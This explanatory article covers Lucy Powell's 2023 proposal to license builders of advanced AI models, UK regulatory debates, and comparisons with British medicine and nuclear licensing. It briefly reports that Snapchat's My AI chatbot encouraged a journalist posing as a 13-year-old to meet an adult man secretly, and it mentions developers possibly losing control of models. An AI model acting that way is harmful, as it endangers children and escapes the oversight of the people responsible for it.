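# Lucy Powell's 2023 proposal to license developers of advanced AI

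## Who is Lucy Powell, and how did Britain regulate technology in early 2023?

In June 2023 Lucy Powell, the opposition Labour Party's spokesperson on digital policy, said that companies should need a licence to build advanced AI models, and pointed to medicines and nuclear power as examples. A licensing rule forbids an activity unless a public authority has given permission in advance. The authority can usually set conditions and withdraw the permission. Britain had no such rule for AI, and Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had announced that spring that it did not intend to pass a new AI law for the time being.

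A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model on which companies can build many different products. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is trained on very large amounts of text to produce and process language. It is one kind of foundation model, according to a House of Lords Library (2023) briefing for peers. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

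Powell has a chemistry degree from King's College London. Before entering Parliament she worked at NESTA, a public body for innovation, where she set up and ran an innovation fund for Manchester. She has been MP for Manchester Central since 2012. As a backbencher she co-founded a cross-party group on social media and introduced a bill on online hate speech. In November 2021 Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, made her shadow secretary of state for digital, culture, media and sport, a post she held until September 2023.

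During that period the government moved the subject to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak created in February 2023 and made responsible for AI policy. Labour did not rearrange its team to match until September, so Powell faced two ministers. Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill*, a page that collects her Commons speeches, shows her questioning the culture secretary on 9 March about gambling. Six days later she asked Michelle Donelan, the first DSIT secretary, whether TikTok on officials' devices posed a security risk.

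### The Online Safety Bill

Before 2023, Powell's comments on regulating technology were mostly about the Online Safety Bill, which set out online platforms' duties towards their users. It gave Ofcom, the communications regulator, powers to investigate companies and fine them up to 10% of their turnover. The bill became law as the Online Safety Act on 26 October 2023.

Labour supported the bill in principle, but Powell criticised its design at the second reading on 19 April 2022, in the first of three speeches in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* (2022). The bill grew out of the idea of a duty of care, which requires a company to examine how its service causes harm and to reduce that harm. Powell thought ministers had drifted from this towards lists of content. Platforms would have to remove illegal material, and the largest would also have duties over content that was "legal but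 harmful" to adults, a category the government had yet to define.

Powell countered that a racist post that nobody reads does much less damage than one that spreads quickly, and that platforms earn more when posts provoke a reaction. She argued that the law should therefore target the systems and business models that spread material, because companies control those but not individual posts. She thought this would also ease much of the free speech dispute, since nobody would need to argue over a list. Damian Hinds, a minister, interjected that the bill already took this approach. Powell replied that none of the leading experts thought so.

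She wanted platforms regulated by risk and not just size, because a small platform can have a dangerous user base. She also wanted stronger criminal liability for executives, protection for whistleblowers, an ombudsman, and a way for individuals to sue.

The government took the opposite approach, and by December 2022 Donelan, then culture secretary, had decided to remove the "legal but harmful" duties for adults. Ministers argued in Parliament on 17 January 2023 that government should not decide which legal content is harmful to adults, and that the duties would push companies to censor lawful speech (Hansard, 2023). In place of the duties they offered a "triple shield", which would require platforms to remove illegal content, remove whatever their own terms ban, and give adults tools to control what they see. The Scottish National Party's speaker complained that nobody had been able to name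 anything the earlier version would have stopped people from saying.

Powell told the Commons on 5 December that removing the adult duties went against the essence of the bill. She had said in an April speech that the government's handling of "legal but harmful" content would please no one, and the two positions are compatible only because she had wanted something stronger in its place. Without the adult duties or a systems-based duty to replace them, platforms would answer to adults mainly for breaches of their own terms, and she pointed to Twitter as a recent example of how easily an owner can rewrite those terms.

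In January 2023, Labour proposed amendments to restore the adult safety duties. Its new clause 4 would have let Ofcom set minimum standards for a platform's terms of service, order a company to amend terms that fell short, and review compliance every year. The government refused these changes but agreed to criminal liability for senior managers who deliberately fail to protect children, a concession Powell welcomed as something Labour had sought from the start.

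Powell overstated how much had been cut from the bill. She told the House on 17 January 2023 that terrorism, racism, self-harm, antisemitism and much else were now completely out of scope. But the bill kept the duty to remove illegal content, and she had herself given terrorism as an example of such content in April 2022. Ministers were also promising a new offence of encouraging self-harm. The bill had lost the duty to deal with lawful material that harms adults, which is a large gap but a narrower one than her list suggests.

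Powell also objected to the delay. On 5 December she opposed a government motion to send part of the bill back to committee so that the government could make its changes. Parliament had already carried the bill over from one session to the next, and it would fall if it did not pass before the current session ended. Rowe (2022), in *The return of the UK's Online Safety Bill*, described the same danger and suggested it was probably one reason ministers had extended the session from spring to autumn 2023. Powell said six months had passed between the two days of the bill's report stage, but the gap was a little under five months, based on the dates in Parallel Parliament's *All 6 Baroness Hodge of Barking contributions to the Online Safety Act* (12 July and 5 December).

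Peter Bone, a Conservative MP, found it odd that an opposition would want less time to scrutinise a bill. Powell answered that more scrutiny now risked losing the bill altogether, and that the Lords could do the scrutinising. She lost by 314 votes to 216, according to the Labour MP Vaz (2022). The bill left the Commons about six weeks later, so the extra scrutiny did less harm than she had feared.

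She concluded that Parliament legislates too slowly to keep up with technology. In April 2022 she had warned that the law could be out of date on the day it took effect, since TikTok had arrived and Facebook had turned towards virtual reality while Parliament was still drafting it. In January 2023 she called the bill a reminder of how slowly government legislates and said MPs would probably have to return to the subject very soon, under a Labour government if necessary. She proposed defining duties by outcomes, so that they could cover new products, and setting up a regulator early, even one with weaker powers than she wanted. She did not mention AI in any of the three speeches. But someone who thinks this way about social media is likely to be impatient with waiting to see how a technology develops, which was roughly the policy the government adopted for AI.

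### The AI white paper

Donelan presented that policy to Parliament on 29 March 2023. The UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), usually called the AI white paper, proposes regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself. A chatbot that summarises articles and one that gives medical advice may run on the same model, but their risks are very different. Ministers therefore declined to assign risk levels to whole sectors or technologies.

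The first step was a set of five principles for all uses of AI:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people should be able to challenge a harmful AI decision

Existing regulators would then apply the principles in their own fields, using the powers they already had. The white paper illustrates this with an imaginary recruitment firm whose software shortlists job applicants. The equality and data protection regulators would work with the inspectorate for employment agencies on joint guidance, which might cover how to test for bias, what the firm should disclose and how a rejected applicant could complain. Ministers did not propose a new AI regulator because they thought one would confuse matters and conflict with existing expert regulators.

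Officials in a set of central government functions would oversee the whole field. They would monitor whether the framework was working, keep a register of AI risks across the economy, scan for new risks and help regulators interpret the principles consistently. Their work would also cover unlikely but very serious dangers, including existential risk, which is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

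None of this was backed by new legislation. The UK Government argued that rigid requirements could hold back innovation and would make it harder to respond as the technology changed. It cited a review by Sir Patrick Vallance that had warned against rushed regulation. After a trial period, and "when parliamentary time allows", ministers expected to introduce a legal duty on regulators to have due regard to the five principles, unless monitoring showed that the voluntary arrangement worked well enough.

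Even that later duty would have bound regulators, not AI companies, and a regulator could have met it by considering a principle and deciding that its sector needed no action. Some regulators had already told the government that they lacked the legal basis to apply the principles.

The difficulty was greatest for the models Powell would later want to license. A regulator of medicines or finance can police the use of a language model in its own sector, but the government acknowledged that large language models themselves were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit. It also acknowledged that a defect in one foundation model could quickly affect every product built on it. It nevertheless judged specific action on foundation models "premature", and worried that putting too much responsibility on their developers would hamper innovation. It came closest to proposing a rule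 for developers when it consulted on a suggestion that the law might require reports on models above a certain size, measured by the computing power used to train them. Such a rule would require companies to tell the government about large models, but not to get permission to build them.

Ministers held to this line into May. Streetguide's *Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2023), a transcript of Commons questions on 3 May, records a challenge from a fellow Conservative, the MP Tim Loughton. He observed that when medical advances such as genetic engineering raise hard questions, Parliament adapts the law and puts robust oversight in place, and he suggested that AI might pose dilemmas on the same scale. Chloe Smith, the new DSIT secretary, replied that the approach would be proportionate, adaptable and favourable to innovation. When the Labour MP Darren Jones asked about AI-made fakes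 in elections, she said the government would look to sector regulators to apply the right guidance and would add a central function to identify risks.

### Powell's speeches of March and April 2023

Speaking for Labour in the Budget debate of 20 March, nine days before the white paper appeared, Powell argued for regulation mainly on economic grounds. She said companies look for certainty, so a country that writes clear rules early will attract them and can also shape the technology according to its own values before China or anyone else does. She wanted Britain to be "the first to set the rules of the game". She criticised ministers for being slow to act on TikTok and the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, and for still not producing the regulation of digital markets they had promised for years. On AI itself she talked mostly about investment, complaining that the government's planned supercomputer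 would have a tenth of the capacity that one American company already had.

She was more specific on 17 April, at the second reading of the Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill. The bill revised GDPR, the data protection rules Britain had inherited from the European Union. Julia Lopez, the minister in charge, presented it as a way to cut paperwork and said it would save small and very small businesses nearly £90 million a year, according to Streetguide's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* (2023).

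Powell criticised the bill as too complicated for business and too weak for everyone else. The first criticism looks less well founded. She said that firms would have to comply with both GDPR and a new set of rules, but Lopez had told the House minutes earlier that a small business already compliant with GDPR would remain compliant. The Conservative Kit Malthouse also worried about the cost of change, however, and warned that even modest tinkering would lead small firms to retrain their staff.

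Powell's second charge was that the bill weakened existing protections for people affected by automated decisions. Lopez said it would make clear when organisations could use automated decision-making and when people could ask for a human to step in. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft's summary of the criticisms, the bill relaxed a prohibition on fully automated decisions about significant matters and left it to the individual to bring a successful complaint afterwards.

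Powell applied this to the workplace, where software was already allocating holidays, assigning roles and rating performance. A low rating could lead to discipline or dismissal, and workers cannot challenge a rating if they do not know that an algorithm produced it. She also raised the problem of bias, since facial recognition trained mostly on white faces is more likely to misidentify a black face, and language models reproduce the limitations of their data and their makers. More broadly, she objected that privacy law protects people individually, while companies pool data to predict and influence the behaviour of whole populations. It is unclear who is accountable if a system built in this way harms a group, and she said the bill did nothing to clarify this.

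Powell also repeated her complaint about slow law-making, this time citing AI. Since the bill first appeared on the Commons agenda the previous September, she said, AI chatbots had become mainstream and an AI-generated picture of the Pope in a puffer coat had fooled the world. But her proposals in April dealt with data: more openness about how companies use algorithms, a national research cloud, and data trusts to help smaller organisations compete with the giants. She did not yet propose any limit on who could build a powerful model.

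## What did Powell propose, and which risks was it meant to address?

Powell made the proposal in an interview with the Guardian on 5 June 2023, the day before she was due to speak at a conference of the trade body techUK. Her main concern, as quoted by Fox News, was "the lack of any regulation of the large language models" that companies can apply across many tools. She wanted rules on how developers build, manage and control these models, and much stricter rules on training them with very large datasets.

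Powell said Britain should be thinking about a system in which "you have to have a licence in order to build these models", and gave medicines and nuclear power as good examples of how to do this. She said the technology was moving so fast that it needed an "active, interventionist" government rather than a laissez-faire one. She named bias, discrimination and surveillance among its possible unintended consequences.

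Powell preferred regulating how companies develop AI over banning particular kinds of it. Fox News contrasted this with a European Union ban on facial recognition tools, although the EU's AI Act was still a proposal.

Several reports made the idea sound firmer and broader than Powell's own words. Fox News wrote that Labour wanted Britain to "prohibit" developers from working on advanced AI tools without a licence. *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023), a news agency report in the Irish Times, said Labour was pushing ministers to "bar" them from doing so. These verbs are not wildly wrong, since a licensing rule does forbid unlicensed work, but Powell had called this a model to think about, which is weaker than a demand. That November, Dawood wrote in *Will Labour grasp the opportunities of new technology?* that Powell had "suggested" licensing, which seems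 about right.

The reporters' paraphrase also covers more companies than Powell's own words do. Powell distinguished large language models from the tools people make with them, and spoke of a licence for building the models. A start-up that adapts another company's model to sort job applications is working on an AI tool, perhaps an advanced one, but has not built a large language model. It would need a licence under the reporters' wording but probably not under Powell's.

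Later in June, Powell explained her reasoning more fully to Tech Monitor, a technology news site. She had raised licensing because she felt the policy debate had left it out. She said developers were building powerful and expensive models with no accountability, no auditing and no understanding of whose data had gone into them. A new regulator could examine a foundation model before release and catch problems such as copyright violations and algorithmic discrimination before they affected the public. The white paper, by contrast, left each regulator to think about its own area.

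Powell's proposal leaves unclear when a company would need permission. If a company needed a licence to build a model, the regulator would have to decide before training, when it could examine only the company, its plans and its data. A regulator checking a model before release could test the model itself, but the company would already have spent its money and have a working copy. A licensing system could include both stages, but Powell did not say whether she wanted that, or how powerful a model would have to be before the rule applied.

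### The World at One interview

On 6 June Powell defended the idea on The World at One, a BBC radio news programme. *Labour's AI attack strategy comes unstuck*, by the Spectator's assistant editor Isabel Hardman, gives the fullest account of the interview. Hardman, who was unimpressed, reports that the presenter, Sarah Montague, asked why Labour had said so little about AI before if it was so worried. Montague also asked whether the government was already doing what Powell wanted, since Sunak was in Washington to discuss AI with President Joe Biden.

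Powell replied that Sunak had come to the subject late, since his AI strategy was only two months old. This argument was awkward for Labour because the party had promised a green paper (a document of proposals for discussion) on digital policy for May, and it had still not appeared.

When Montague asked how the regulation would work, Powell said, "I don't have all the answers." She said she would quickly set up a group to work with the government on "guard rails", and that the group could look at nuclear power and medicines for similar models. She had also suggested that an arm's-length body, which operates at some distance from ministers, could run the licensing.

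In the interview, Montague also asked Powell whether she had tried ChatGPT or Bard, Google's chatbot. Powell said she had asked for jokes about the Conservative Party, but that the system had refused to be political. She called its ability to write articles remarkable and said her teenage children had tried, without success, to use it for homework.

Hardman thought the interview showed a wider fault in Labour, which kept promising to do things better than the government without analysing the problem or explaining why it would be more competent. She acknowledged that most MPs seemed to know very little about AI, and that it was perhaps unfair to single Powell out.

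The position was thin, as Hardman wrote, but an opposition party has no civil servants to draft a licensing scheme, and the next general election was at least half a year away. Hetan Shah, chief executive of the British Academy, told Tech Monitor that both parties were sensible not to publish policies too early, because they get lost. He described both parties' AI proposals as probably "signals of intent" and not yet worked-out policy. Politicians can also reasonably leave technical rules to experts, and the government was still consulting on its white paper.

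This defence is only partly convincing. Powell could have said, without help from officials, roughly which companies she had in mind and whether she wanted to control a model's training or its release. These are political choices, and an expert group would have needed answers to them before it could draft anything.

There was also some doubt about whether Powell spoke for her party. Since the creation of DSIT, it had been unclear which shadow minister was responsible for AI, and party insiders accused her of "freelancing". But Starmer supported her general direction on 13 June, when he said Britain must "fast forward" on AI regulation (UKTN, 2023).

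### Was the white paper "defunct"?

Powell raised the issue in the Commons the next day. Hansard's *Parliamentary Debates* (2023) records her asking Chloe Smith, the DSIT secretary, whether she agreed "with the Prime Minister that her AI White Paper is now defunct". Powell added that the data bill did not mention AI, that the Online Safety Bill was not a good example of acting quickly, and that an expert had called the government's semiconductor strategy "flaccid". She said the government needed to get organised at home if it wanted to lead internationally.

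Smith did not answer the question about the white paper. She said the government would lead at home and overseas and change public services, that this approach was pro-innovation, and that the opposition could do a lot better.

Smith had been clearer a few minutes earlier. When Alan Brown of the Scottish National Party asked whether she would legislate on AI, she restated the white paper's plan and invited MPs to respond to the consultation. Sir Jeremy Wright, a Conservative, then made an argument close to Powell's, saying the lesson of the Online Safety Bill was to regulate quickly rather than wait for a technology to develop before trying to fit rules to it. Smith replied that regulation was different from legislation, and that existing regulators could act without a new law.

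Alex Davies-Jones, a shadow minister in Powell's team, also called the white paper out of date, and asked what Smith was doing to give workers the digital skills they would need. Smith pointed to £30 million for courses that help people from disadvantaged backgrounds move into AI. She also said she had "not seen any substance to Labour's approach in this field", a complaint similar to Hardman's. Powell spoke minutes later but did not mention the licence, Labour's most substantial idea on the subject.

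Sunak had not called the white paper defunct, or mentioned it at all, in his speech opening London Tech Week two days before. In the published text, *PM London Tech Week speech* (Sunak, 2023), he announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. He also promised £100 million for an expert taskforce and a global summit on AI safety later in the year. He acknowledged that pioneers of AI were warning of dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all".

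Observers disagreed about how much had changed. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *UK's regulatory approach to AI continues to shift* (2023) describes the speech as part of a shift from putting innovation first towards greater regulation. Hayward (2023), in *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?*, thought only the rhetoric had changed, because Sunak had yet to propose any new regulation. He also noted that in April the government had presented the taskforce mainly as a way to build British AI models and help the economy grow, with less emphasis on safety. Hayward's reading fits the facts better, because the measures in the speech were research, diplomacy and voluntary access, none of which put a legal duty on developers.

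So the white paper was still government policy on 14 June, and Powell was wrong to attribute the opposite view to Sunak. Her claim that it was out of date is easier to defend. Croft (2023) reported in *AI development should require a license, says UK's Labour Party* on 6 June that some industry experts were already saying the same. In March ministers had judged specific action on foundation models premature, and eleven weeks later the prime minister was arranging early access to the most advanced ones. But the companies gave this access voluntarily, and unlike a licence, it gave the government no power to stop them from releasing a model that worried its researchers.

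### Present harms and extinction

In a speech to technology leaders in July, Powell gave more detail about the harms she had in mind. New Statesman's *Labour says government approach to AI leaves workers disadvantaged* (2023) describes the speech from an advance text that Tech Monitor had seen. She planned to say that the country faced a choice over whether AI would benefit people who already had wealth and power, as happened with deindustrialisation, or society more widely. Workers could face "biased algorithms and robot firing". Labour would make sure that technology for surveillance, performance management, hiring and firing was designed with workers' safety in mind, and a new body called Skills England would improve training.

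She had made the comparison with deindustrialisation before, in the Guardian interview and to Tech Monitor. She told Tech Monitor that the jobs most at risk were lower-paid ones in distribution, processing and call centres. Many of these had come to places that lost their industry in the 1980s, so the same communities could suffer again.

None of this concerns extinction, which other people were discussing a lot that spring. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also calls for action on the harm AI was already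 doing, so the signatories did not have to choose between the two.

Matt Clifford, Sunak's adviser on the taskforce, gave a similar warning on TalkTV on the day of Powell's Guardian interview. He said people could already use AI to create recipes for biological weapons or to launch large cyberattacks, and that the models he expected within two years could make such threats deadly enough to kill "many humans – not all humans". He treated extinction as a separate danger, which would arise if people created an intelligence greater than their own, and said the chance of it was "not zero". He wanted global regulation of AI developers. Many headlines reduced this to AI killing many humans within two years, and Clifford later said they did not reflect his views, according to IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister’s adviser warns*.

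The Irish Times and The Independent (*AI could ‘kill many humans’ within two years, warns Sunak adviser*) both put Powell's proposal at the end of their reports on Clifford, so a reader could easily have concluded that Labour wanted licences to prevent a catastrophe. The Independent also quoted the technology minister Paul Scully, who told the techUK conference that people who talked only about a "Terminator-style scenario" would miss the good that AI was already doing.

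Powell does not seem to have addressed existential risk. In her reported remarks from June and July, she neither endorsed nor dismissed the warnings about it. She cited nuclear power, along with medicines, as an example of an industry that needs permission to operate, which does not necessarily mean she had a disaster in mind.

Davies-Jones went a little further in a Commons debate on 29 June (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). She recognised concerns about risks "from the immediate to the existential" and said they needed careful handling. She asked the minister what he thought of regulating foundation models now, and said the white paper's "test and learn" approach amounted to "hurt first, fix later". But she spent much more of the speech on jobs, skills and broadband.

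Requiring a licence to build models would do little about several of the harms that Powell stressed, including job losses. Jobs disappear when a system works well, so call centres could close even if a regulator tested a model thoroughly and found nothing wrong with it. To prevent this, the regulator would have to refuse licences on economic grounds, which Powell never suggested. Her remedies for lost jobs were training and industrial strategy.

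Surveillance and automated dismissal depend mostly on what an employer decides to do. The software that allocates shifts or rates performance may not contain a large language model, in which case its maker would not need a licence. The same is true of facial recognition, which Powell had criticised in April.

The case for licensing is stronger when the fault is in the model. Companies that build on a biased model can inherit the bias, and they usually cannot inspect the training data. A regulator could help all of them by checking the model once. But it could not foresee every use, and the white paper's argument that risk depends on use also applies to bias. Licensing suits copyright better, since the copying takes place during training and the developer is best placed to know what it copied.

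On 14 June, Alan Brown gave the Commons an example that falls somewhere between the two. Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, had encouraged a journalist posing as a 13-year-old girl to meet a 35-year-old man and suggested ways to hide the meeting from her parents. A licensing authority could have tested whether the underlying model gives such advice. But Snapchat made the chatbot available to children, and Smith replied that the Online Safety Bill would cover the case.

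Licensing best suits the dangers Clifford described, which Powell hardly mentioned, and is a worse fit for most of the risks she discussed. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the danger comes from the model's own abilities, which any user with bad intentions may be able to use. Compensation or a fine afterwards would be little use. Developers might also lose control of a system before they release it, so even a check before release could come too late.

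Powell did not present the licence as a complete answer. She told Tech Monitor that she would not rule out regulating or even banning some uses of AI later. She also said that protecting workers from automated decisions was a priority, with details likely to follow in the green paper. If Labour had adopted both the licence and rules on use, employers would have answered for how they used AI at work, and the licensing body could have concentrated on the training data and built-in faults that employers cannot see.

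## Could AI be licensed like medicines or nuclear power?

Powell mentioned medicines and nuclear power together, but Britain licenses them in very different ways. A drug company needs a licence for each medicine late in its development, before it can sell the product. A nuclear company needs a licence for its site before it starts building a reactor. An AI licence could copy either system, and the choice would affect which companies needed a licence and when.

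### How Britain licenses a medicine

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides whether a company may sell a medicine in the UK. It looks at data on safety, quality and effectiveness (MHRA, 2023), while others decide whether the country needs the drug. The health department decides what to buy, and a separate institute decides what the NHS should offer.

According to MHRA's *Types of application for marketing authorisations (legal basis of applications)*, a company with a new active substance normally has to submit full laboratory and clinical data. The data must show that the benefits outweigh the risks for each condition the company wants to treat. Makers of generic copies can leave out the clinical trials if their product has the same active substance and form as an established medicine and behaves the same way in the body.

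The agency's work starts before a medicine is licensed and continues afterwards. It approves clinical trials in the UK, inspects factories and laboratories, collects reports of suspected side effects once patients are taking the medicine, and can act against people who supply unlicensed medicines illegally. But the licence controls sale, so a company can invent a compound and study it in the laboratory for years without one.

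### How Britain licenses a nuclear site

Under a 1965 law, nobody may use a site to install or operate a nuclear reactor without a licence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) treats installation as starting with the first concrete or component that matters for nuclear safety, so a company can clear the ground before it has a licence.

A nuclear site licence belongs to a named company and covers a defined site, and the company cannot transfer it. Before granting it, the regulator checks that the site is suitable and that the company has the staff and management to control the hazard. The company can submit its detailed safety report on construction later, but must do so before safety-related building work begins. It also needs insurance, because it is liable for nuclear damage even when nobody can prove it was at fault.

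Nuclear site licences typically carry 36 standard conditions. Most set a goal and let the company work out how to meet it. The regulator can change the conditions at any time and can add hold points, where work stops until the regulator consents to the next stage. A licence can last until the company has decommissioned and cleaned up the site, which for a power station may mean 60 years of operation and several decades of dismantling.

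The licensing systems for medicines and nuclear power overlap a little. The MHRA inspects companies as well as products, and a reactor designer can ask the nuclear regulator to assess a design before anyone applies to build it. But that assessment is optional and does not replace the site licence.

### What would an AI licence cover?

A developer would need a nuclear-style licence before training a model. The regulator would look at the company's security, staff and testing plans, and could require the developer to get approval at set points during training or before employees started using the model. This is closer to Powell's phrase about a licence "to build these models". A medicines-style licence would apply to the finished model, which is closer to the check before release that she described to Tech Monitor.

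The licensing systems for medicines and nuclear power are both hard to transfer to AI. The MHRA, the UK's medicines regulator, can compare benefits with risks because a medicine has a short list of approved uses, and a company that wants to add another has to produce evidence for it. A general-purpose model has no such list. A regulator could test whether the model helps people make weapons or discriminates against job applicants, but could not show that its benefits outweigh its risks across everything people might do with it.

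The route for generics would not transfer easily either. A regulator might want a quick process for a model that a second company has adapted from a licensed one, but even modest retraining can change how a model behaves. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that later retraining makes it harder for the original developer to see the risks further down the chain (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He also said the MHRA was unusual among British regulators in being able to question the developer of an underlying model. But it could only demand changes for use in medical devices, so the model's other users would not benefit.

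The nuclear system would be difficult to apply to AI because it requires operators to understand their reactor's design and safe limits, and AI developers understand their models much less well. *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, uses the common term "black box" because developers cannot always trace how a model turns a particular input into an answer. A developer could therefore report how a model behaved in tests and what safeguards surround it, but could not give the engineering argument that a nuclear regulator expects.

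*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, suggested what the evidence might be. It proposed that developers assess a model's risks before release, let outside experts examine the model, use the results to decide whether to release it, and keep monitoring it afterwards. It described licensing as one possible way to enforce such standards, alongside giving a supervisory authority the power to punish breaches. The paper appeared a month after Powell's interview and is far more detailed, but it too left open whether a licence should cover development or only release.

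### Which models would need one?

A licence to build a model needs a threshold that a company can check before it starts. The usual candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. This is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are small pieces of text in the training data. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

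As an illustration, suppose a company plans a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

This hypothetical model would be just above the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The company would then have duties such as testing and reporting serious incidents, but it would not need permission. A licensing law could use the same threshold.

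If the company used 8 trillion tokens instead, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24 and the model would fall below the line, though it would probably be almost as capable. Any threshold has this problem at the edges. Compute also has more serious weaknesses:

- Training methods improve, so developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations each year.
- A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one and pass on much of its ability.
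- The formula ignores the computing power a model uses when it answers questions, and more of this can make its answers much better.
- A specialised model trained on biological data may be dangerous although it is small.

The threshold also becomes too low over time. In 2023 it would have covered only the very largest models, but many have crossed it since, and a regulator that never raised it would spend time on models that are no longer remarkable.

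In June 2026 the American government chose a measure other than compute. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule* describes a classified process for testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and deciding which models the government should review. These tests measure one of the dangers directly, which compute does not. But officials can only test a model that exists, so the results could determine whether a developer needs a licence to release a model, but not whether it needs one to build it. If the test is secret, a developer also cannot be sure in advance whether its model will meet the threshold. A British scheme could sensibly use both measures, with compute determining who must apply before training and tests determining the terms of release.

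### Penalties, foreign companies and open models

Powell did not say what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Directors of a nuclear company can be prosecuted if they consented to a health and safety offence or caused it through neglect. Powell might have favoured a similar rule for AI, since she supported criminal liability in the Online Safety Bill. Withdrawing a licence is a weaker penalty for an AI developer than for a reactor operator, because the developer would still have the trained model. The regulator would also need the power to make the developer stop offering or using it.

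Most of the leading developers are American, which is a serious problem for a licence to build. The Office for Nuclear Regulation licenses sites in Great Britain, so a licence modelled on it would cover a company that trains a model in Britain but not one that trains in Texas and sells to British customers over the internet. The MHRA avoids this problem because it regulates medicines supplied in the UK, wherever they were developed. A country that imports most of its advanced AI would therefore benefit more from a medicines-style licence, even though Powell's wording is closer to the nuclear model. However, a developer might keep a model out of Britain to avoid the process, because Britain is a much smaller market than the US or the EU.

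Neither medicine licensing nor nuclear licensing deals well with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the trained parameters) so that anyone can download and run them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control once they have published the weights. The MHRA can order checks on batches of a medicine, and the nuclear regulator oversees fewer than 40 fixed sites, but nobody can recall every copy of a published file.

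A licence could still require British developers to get permission before publishing a model. If a foreign developer published one without permission, the British authorities could only act against the companies that host it or build it into products. In the US, such a rule might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free speech protections regardless.

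### Would licences protect the largest companies?

Few people responded to Powell's proposal itself. Hardman did, and mostly criticised its lack of detail. The most relevant comment on its design came from an unnamed industry source, who told Dawood in November 2023 that Labour frontbenchers had discussed licensing, but that it would need a "tiered approach" to avoid disadvantaging smaller businesses.

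That worry came from a wider argument that began before Powell spoke. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Critics saw a market leader asking the government to hinder its competitors. They warned of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules or the regulator to serve their own interests.

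A large company can spread the cost of tests, security and legal advice over many more customers than a start-up can. The nuclear regulator also charges applicants for the cost of assessing their applications, and can schedule those applications around its limited staff. Under a similar system, a start-up could wait months for an AI licence while its established rivals kept selling.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded in February 2024 that this danger was "real and growing". It said companies might lobby for favourable rules, or officials without technical knowledge might come to depend on a small group of private experts. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned the committee against a "government-protected cartel". But the firm invests in AI start-ups, and the committee observed that developers of open and closed models were each seeking rules that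 suited them. Altman's interest in licensing and his critics' interest in avoiding it are both reasons to check the design carefully.

Tiered rules would address part of the objection, and the MHRA already uses a similar approach. Makers of low-risk medical devices can certify their own products, while makers of riskier ones need a certificate from an independent body. Companies that sell nicotine e-cigarettes must notify the agency but do not need its approval. An AI law could similarly place no requirements on most developers, require some to register their models, and require licences only for developers of the most advanced models.

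An exemption for small developers would leave most British AI companies outside the licensing scheme. The UK has about 3,170 AI companies, 60% of them very small, according to the Lords report, and the committee expected only a small proportion to build large language models. Licensing could still harm the others indirectly, because many start-ups build on open models. If those became scarcer, the start-ups would have to rely on a few large suppliers. The committee therefore asked ministers to ensure that regulation did not stifle providers of low-risk open models.

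Exempting small companies also carries a risk, because they can build dangerous models. In *Licensing and regulation of smaller licensee organisations with lower hazard installations*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation acknowledges that smaller companies face particular difficulties and promises a proportionate approach. For example, a research reactor with few staff may rely more on outside technical help, but it still needs a licence. An AI regulator could likewise offer small developers free advice or a simpler application, and base exemptions on what the model can do.

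The other common reply is that the regulator should be independent. Katherine Holden of techUK told the Lords committee in October 2023 that a central AI body should be independent of ministers and report almost directly to Parliament. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute said that regulators had told his researchers much the same. Both were discussing the white paper's central support for existing regulators, not endorsing a licence, and techUK wanted those regulators to keep the main role.

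A regulator that is independent of ministers can still depend on industry, where most of the expertise is. When Sunak's government appointed the investor Ian Hogarth to lead its AI taskforce, he had to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models. The Lords committee found no suggestion that his investments had influenced policy, but wanted more openness about such arrangements. A licensing body would need many experts with similar backgrounds. It could train its own, but Birtwistle pointed out that regulators in comparable fields such as aviation and medicines cost tens of millions of pounds a year.

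Some proposals were less strict than licensing. Ostmann mentioned one, similar to the reporting rule in the white paper's consultation, that would make companies register their models and report what the models can do. This would cost a start-up much less than a licence. The Lords committee went further and called for compulsory safety tests of high-risk models, because it thought relying on voluntary promises from a few companies would be "naïve".

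### The American experience in 2026

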